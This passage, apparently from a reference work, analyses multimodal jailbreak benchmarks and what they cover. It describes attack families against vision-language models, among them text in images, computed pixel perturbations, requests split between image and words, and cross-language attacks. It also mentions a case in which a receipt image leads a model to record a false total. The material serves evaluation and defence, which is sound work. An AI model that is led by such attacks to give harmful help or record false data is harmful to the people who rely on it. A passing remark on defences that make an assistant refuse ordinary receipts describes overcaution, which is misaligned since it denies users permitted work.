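With all five methods, the two models look equally vulnerable. The newer model would look far worse on a benchmark with only BAP and IDEATOR, and about twice as good on one with only MML and FC-Attack. Both results would be accurate for the methods covered. Readers can't tell from a single average which of the three situations applies.

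The MML row also has a success rate that doesn't fit the reported sampling method. Gallivanone and colleagues say they chose one fixed set of attacks per method and reused it for every model. In the first category that set has 80 attacks, so every success rate should be a multiple of 1.25%. Opus 4.6's rate is 71.95%, which fits 59 successes in 82 attempts. The samples must have differed between models, though hardly enough to explain a fall from 56% to 3%.

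### What the large test sets cover

Two test sets from 2024 appear in most later work. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 text-image pairs, three for each of 1,680 harmful requests. JailBreakV-28K has 28,000 items, but this total overstates its coverage of image attacks because 20,000 of them put the attack in the typed text. The other 8,000 put it in the picture, using generated images or text in the image.

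*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on variety, with 13 attacks and 15 defences collected in one set of tools and run on ten open models, such as Qwen3-VL, and eight commercial ones, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The number 13 depends on what counts as one attack, since its description names 17 methods, several of them variants of each other. CrowdStrike's count of more than 185 techniques raised the same difficulty.

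The requests also vary in form, and can seek advice ("How would someone forge a receipt?"), give an order or state an intention. The pictures vary less. GPT-4o wrote the requests, and an image generator then made each picture from the prompt "a photo of" followed by a keyword from the request. A set built this way has no floor plans or circuit diagrams, so it can't cover requests that depend on such drawings.

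Each answer is scored on three things: how harmful it is, whether it does what the request asked, and how much detail it gives. The scores distinguish cases that a plain success rate counts the same, such as a vague answer about a catastrophic weapon and a precise one about a petty fraud. Jia and colleagues report that models differ considerably in which attacks they resist. Some defences made answers much less harmful but also less helpful, while others preserved helpfulness but left weaknesses. A company that compared defences by attack success rate alone would favour the first kind, even if its assistant refused to process ordinary receipts.

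PHANTOM, from June 2026, is the largest of these sets in number of attacks, with 47,524 pairs. It merges requests from four older sets, including the three just described, and adds 747 on child safety that GPT-5.4 helped to write. After Gallivanone and colleagues removed near-duplicates, 7,826 requests in 55 subcategories remained. They call this sufficient coverage of the categories, which seems fair for hazards. It says little about mechanisms, because the pairs come from only five attack methods. (Different parts of the paper count five, four and three, but the breakdown of the data has five.)

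The five attack methods in PHANTOM also contribute very different numbers of pairs. BAP and MML account for more than 13,000 each and IDEATOR for 1,889, so IDEATOR covers at most 24% of the requests. Gallivanone and colleagues had also tried other methods, including FigStep and HADES, on 50 samples against one model. They mainly kept the methods with the best balance of success and computing time. That is a sensible way to build a large set with limited computing time, but it favours attacks that work, so the average success rate across PHANTOM overstates how often a typical known attack would succeed. A single classifier judged all the answers from nine open and six commercial models.

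| Test set | Size | Kinds of harm | Attack methods | Models tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MM-SafetyBench | 5,040 pairs | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 28,000 pairs | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | 1,500 requests | 50 | 13 | 18 |
| PHANTOM | 47,524 pairs | 55 | 5 | 15 |
| MLCommons v0.5, images | 400 prompts | 5 | 2 | 5 |

OmniSafeBench-MM has the most attack methods but only 1,500 requests, so the number of requests in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many methods it has. The next table sorts the methods into the five groups that this reference uses.

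| What carries the attack | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | OmniSafeBench-MM | PHANTOM | MLCommons v0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the image | Yes | Yes | FigStep, FigStep-Pro, HADES, QR-Attack | FC-Attack, CS-DJ | Undisclosed |
| Computed pixel changes | No | No | Seven methods, such as BAP | BAP | Undisclosed |
| Request divided between inputs | Generated pictures | Generated pictures | MML, HIMRD | MML, some IDEATOR pairs | Undisclosed |
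| Speech, other sound, video | No | No | No | No | No |
| Training data | No | No | No | No | No |

Some placements are debatable. HADES also contains a computed perturbation, and MML hides written words in its pictures. Four methods in OmniSafeBench-MM don't appear in its column because they fit no row well: CS-DJ and VisCRA, which are meant to distract the model, and JOOD and SI-Attack, which change or shuffle the input until it no longer resembles safety training data. One method can easily count towards different entries, as with CS-DJ, which is in PHANTOM's column under text in the image because Gallivanone and colleagues group it there.

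At this level of detail, OmniSafeBench-MM and PHANTOM both cover three of the five groups, although OmniSafeBench-MM has 13 attacks and PHANTOM has 5. The difference shows only in a finer catalogue. Tests on finished models can reasonably leave out attacks on training data, but there is no similar reason to leave out audio and video if the assistant accepts voice messages.

The table also covers only jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. This gap matters more to the company, because none of these sets includes an attack like the restaurant owner's receipt. A model could resist all 47,524 pairs in PHANTOM and still record his false total.

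### The resilience gap

Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe the v0.5 benchmark, which tests each model twice to separate the effect of the attacks from unsafe answers that the model gives anyway:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate, ordinary prompts} - \text{safe rate, same prompts under attack}$$

If 80% of a model's answers are safe on unaltered requests and 60% are safe under attack, the gap is 20 percentage points. This gap can't be calculated from PHANTOM's published results because they don't include rates for the unaltered requests.

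For models that read images, the ordinary prompts come from a public set called MSTS, which has 400 prompts built from 200 pictures. One picture shows a container of bleach. In one version of the prompt the user asks "Should I drink this?", and in the other the user says they intend to drink it. The picture and the words are each harmless alone, so these prompts already divide their meaning between two inputs before any attack. The team then applied two attack tactics to every prompt and sent the modified prompts to five open-weight models.

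| Hazard | Safe, ordinary | Safe, under attack | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 93.3% | 63.4% | 29.9 |
| Other | 87.6% | 58.8% | 28.8 |
| Non-violent crimes | 79.7% | 51.4% | 28.3 |
| Sex-related crimes | 85.3% | 62.5% | 22.8 |
| Violent crimes | 74.0% | 60.4% | 13.6 |
| All | 83.3% | 58.0% | 25.3 |

Violent crimes have the smallest gap because the models already gave more unsafe answers in that category than in any other before the attack, which left less room for an increase. A model that never refuses anything has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not show that a model is safe, and the gap is useful only alongside the two rates it is calculated from.

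The overall gap also depends on which tactics are tested. The first tactic made one model give an unsafe answer every time and never worked on another model. The second lowered every model's safety score by between 3 and 20 points. The overall gap was 25.3 points and both tactics count equally, so the first must have lowered scores by at least 30 points on average. A benchmark with only the second tactic would have shown a gap of 20 points or less for the same models.

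MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* notes that safety under attack fell even further for models that read images than for text-only models, where it fell 19.8 points. The comparison is weak because the text benchmark used different prompts, 39 models and at least 19 tactics, some of which had almost no effect and pulled the average down. The announcement also says that attacks compromised all models, but one of the five that read images was safer under attack than before. Goel and colleagues suggest that attacks can confuse a model into giving harmless answers, or that some models are better at noticing an attack than at recognising an ordinary dangerous question.

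### Secret attacks and outside checks

In the benchmark's results, Goel and colleagues call the tactics only Tactic 1 and Tactic 2. They withhold the attack texts and the names of the source papers so that malicious users can't copy the attacks before developers have defences. They described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested models. Secrecy also keeps the benchmark usable for longer, since a developer who has the exact prompts can train a model to refuse them and little else.

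Outside readers can't tell how far this benchmark tested attacks through images, or whether it tested them at all. Goel and colleagues' own classification includes a class of attacks on vision-language models that change only the typed text, and readers can't check whether either of the benchmark's two tactics belongs to that class.

PHANTOM offers every pair for download, so any tester can count the methods, find the uneven sampling and rerun the attacks. Developers can also train on the pairs, so a low success rate on a future model may only mean that the model was trained on PHANTOM.

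Withholding the prompts seems justified, but there is less reason to withhold the type of attack. Public catalogues already define typographic attacks and perturbations, so a label such as "text in the image, one template" would give an attacker no new information. It would also let readers fill in the cells marked "Undisclosed" in the table above. An auditor with private access could confirm that the prompts match their labels. Goel and colleagues say they are preparing to share results by attack family and are considering controlled access for researchers.

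MLCommons planned to release v1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with more input types, several languages and public results for named models. In June it still listed v0.5 as a draft release, and v1.0 followed in October. Version 1.0 uses the public taxonomy that Maple and colleagues released in February, which resolves much of the complaint about coverage, but only for text. The two anonymous tactics in v0.5 do not yet have a replacement for images.

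### When the judge errs

A cell in the grid isn't really covered if the judge can't recognise a success there. Let $v$ be the true share of unsafe answers, $a$ the share of unsafe answers that the judge passes as safe, and $b$ the share of safe answers that it flags as unsafe. The test then reports an unsafe rate of

$$o = v(1-a) + (1-v)\,b$$

If the judge's error rates $a$ and $b$ are the same with and without the attack, they shrink the measured gap to $(1-a-b)$ times its true size. For images, Goel and colleagues measured $a = 5.5\%$ and $b = 9.0\%$, so a reported gap of 25.3 points would correspond to a true gap of 29.6. But they measured these rates on unaltered prompts, and the rates may differ under attack because an attack can change the form of the answers. The judge also works from a written description of the picture, because models often misunderstood the pictures. This description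 might no longer fit if a tactic altered the picture.

The text benchmark provides evidence that the judge's error rates do change. On 921 examples combined with the attack techniques, the judge had error rates of $a = 17.1\%$ and $b = 29.7\%$. If $b$ were the same on ordinary prompts, a model whose answers were all safe would score only 70.3% on them, yet the 39 models averaged 79.9%. The judge must therefore have raised fewer false alarms on ordinary prompts than on the attacked examples.

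The judge's errors could badly distort the gap between scores on ordinary prompts and scores on attacks. If the judge flagged 10% of safe answers to ordinary prompts and 30% of safe answers to attacks, a perfectly safe model would appear to have a gap of 20 points, about the average that the benchmark found. Such errors probably don't explain the whole result, because a few tactics lowered scores far more than others on the same models. But the judge's error rate could also differ between tactics.

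In February 2026, Maple and colleagues published their taxonomy and method but withheld the test results, because nobody had analysed how reliable the judge was for each type of attack. They argue that an average accuracy can hide an attack on which the judge fails consistently. For example, two attacks might each draw unsafe answers 40% of the time. If the judge misses 5% of the unsafe answers to the first and half of those to the second, which are embedded in a long story, the reported rates are 38% and 20%. A developer relying on these rates would wrongly prioritise defences against the first attack.

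Checking this requires people to label answers by hand. With 100 labelled unsafe answers for an attack type, an error rate of 17% has a margin of about 7 points either way. Labelling that many for each of the 17 leaves of the MLCommons taxonomy requires 1,700 unsafe answers, plus roughly as many safe ones to measure false alarms.

In PHANTOM, Gallivanone and colleagues counted an attack as a failure when a commercial service returned an empty response. A content filter had probably stopped these attacks. Claude models returned empty responses much more often than the others. Counting them as failures is right for a company that buys the whole service, but it doesn't show whether the model itself would have refused, and some products built on the model may not include the filter.

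### Whether a result holds in another language

None of these grids includes language as a dimension. *AILuminate Security* covers only English, so its results may not apply to Spanish-language use in, for example, a company's Mexico office.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) tests models on the same harmful scenarios across two languages and two input types. Twenty-six experienced red teamers wrote 363 scenarios in English: 167 about illegal activities, 68 about disinformation and 128 about other unethical behaviour. Each scenario has a text-only version and a version with text and an image, and both use the same attack strategy. Two native speakers translated all the scenarios into Mexican Spanish, and a third person checked the translations. Each model therefore received 1,452 prompts, one for every combination of scenario, language and input type.

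The study's conclusion, as its title states, is that language and input type change where a model is weak. With 363 prompts per cell, a success rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 4 points, but for disinformation the margin is nearly 10, so only large differences between the kinds of harm mean much. The translators kept close to the English and didn't adapt the scenarios to Mexico. This makes the two languages easier to compare, but it measures how well English attacks work in Spanish. Attacks that a Mexican user would invent might succeed more often.

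A tester might hope to save work by testing each language with typed text and each input type in English, then inferring the rest. The results of Derner and Batistič, who compared typed requests with pictured ones, show how this can fail. Llama 4 Scout complied with 11% of typed English requests, 4% of pictured English ones and 5% of typed Slovenian ones. If language and input type had separate effects that simply add up, the rate for pictured Slovenian requests would be

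$$5 + (4 - 11) = -2$$

percent, or in practice zero. It was 22%. The one cell that such a tester would have skipped was the most dangerous of the four.

Some cells may be safer to skip than others. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows images with pixel changes computed using captions in another language that still led models to describe the images wrongly in English. If this holds generally, testing whether computed pixel changes cause wrong descriptions would require fewer languages than testing attacks that use readable text. However, the evidence is limited to selected examples, and a wrong caption is easier to cause than a jailbreak.

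*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) covers more of the grid for readable text. It has 100,440 pairs in ten languages and separates risks that come mainly from the image from those that come mainly from the text. The image part has equal numbers of plain pictures, pictures of text and mixtures, with the written words redrawn in each language's script. Much of the size comes from translation, since about 10,000 pairs each appear in ten languages. This extends coverage of languages but not of mechanisms.

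Conversation length is another dimension of coverage. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites work on automated attacks in several languages, in which models became much more vulnerable as conversations went on, and tests with single English prompts substantially underestimated the risk. With ten languages and either one turn or several, the company's 500 possible cells become 10,000. At 30 tries each, that is 300,000 prompts, so the company will have to choose which cells to test. It could start with the languages its employees use and the kinds of photos and voice messages they send, and list the cells it did not test.
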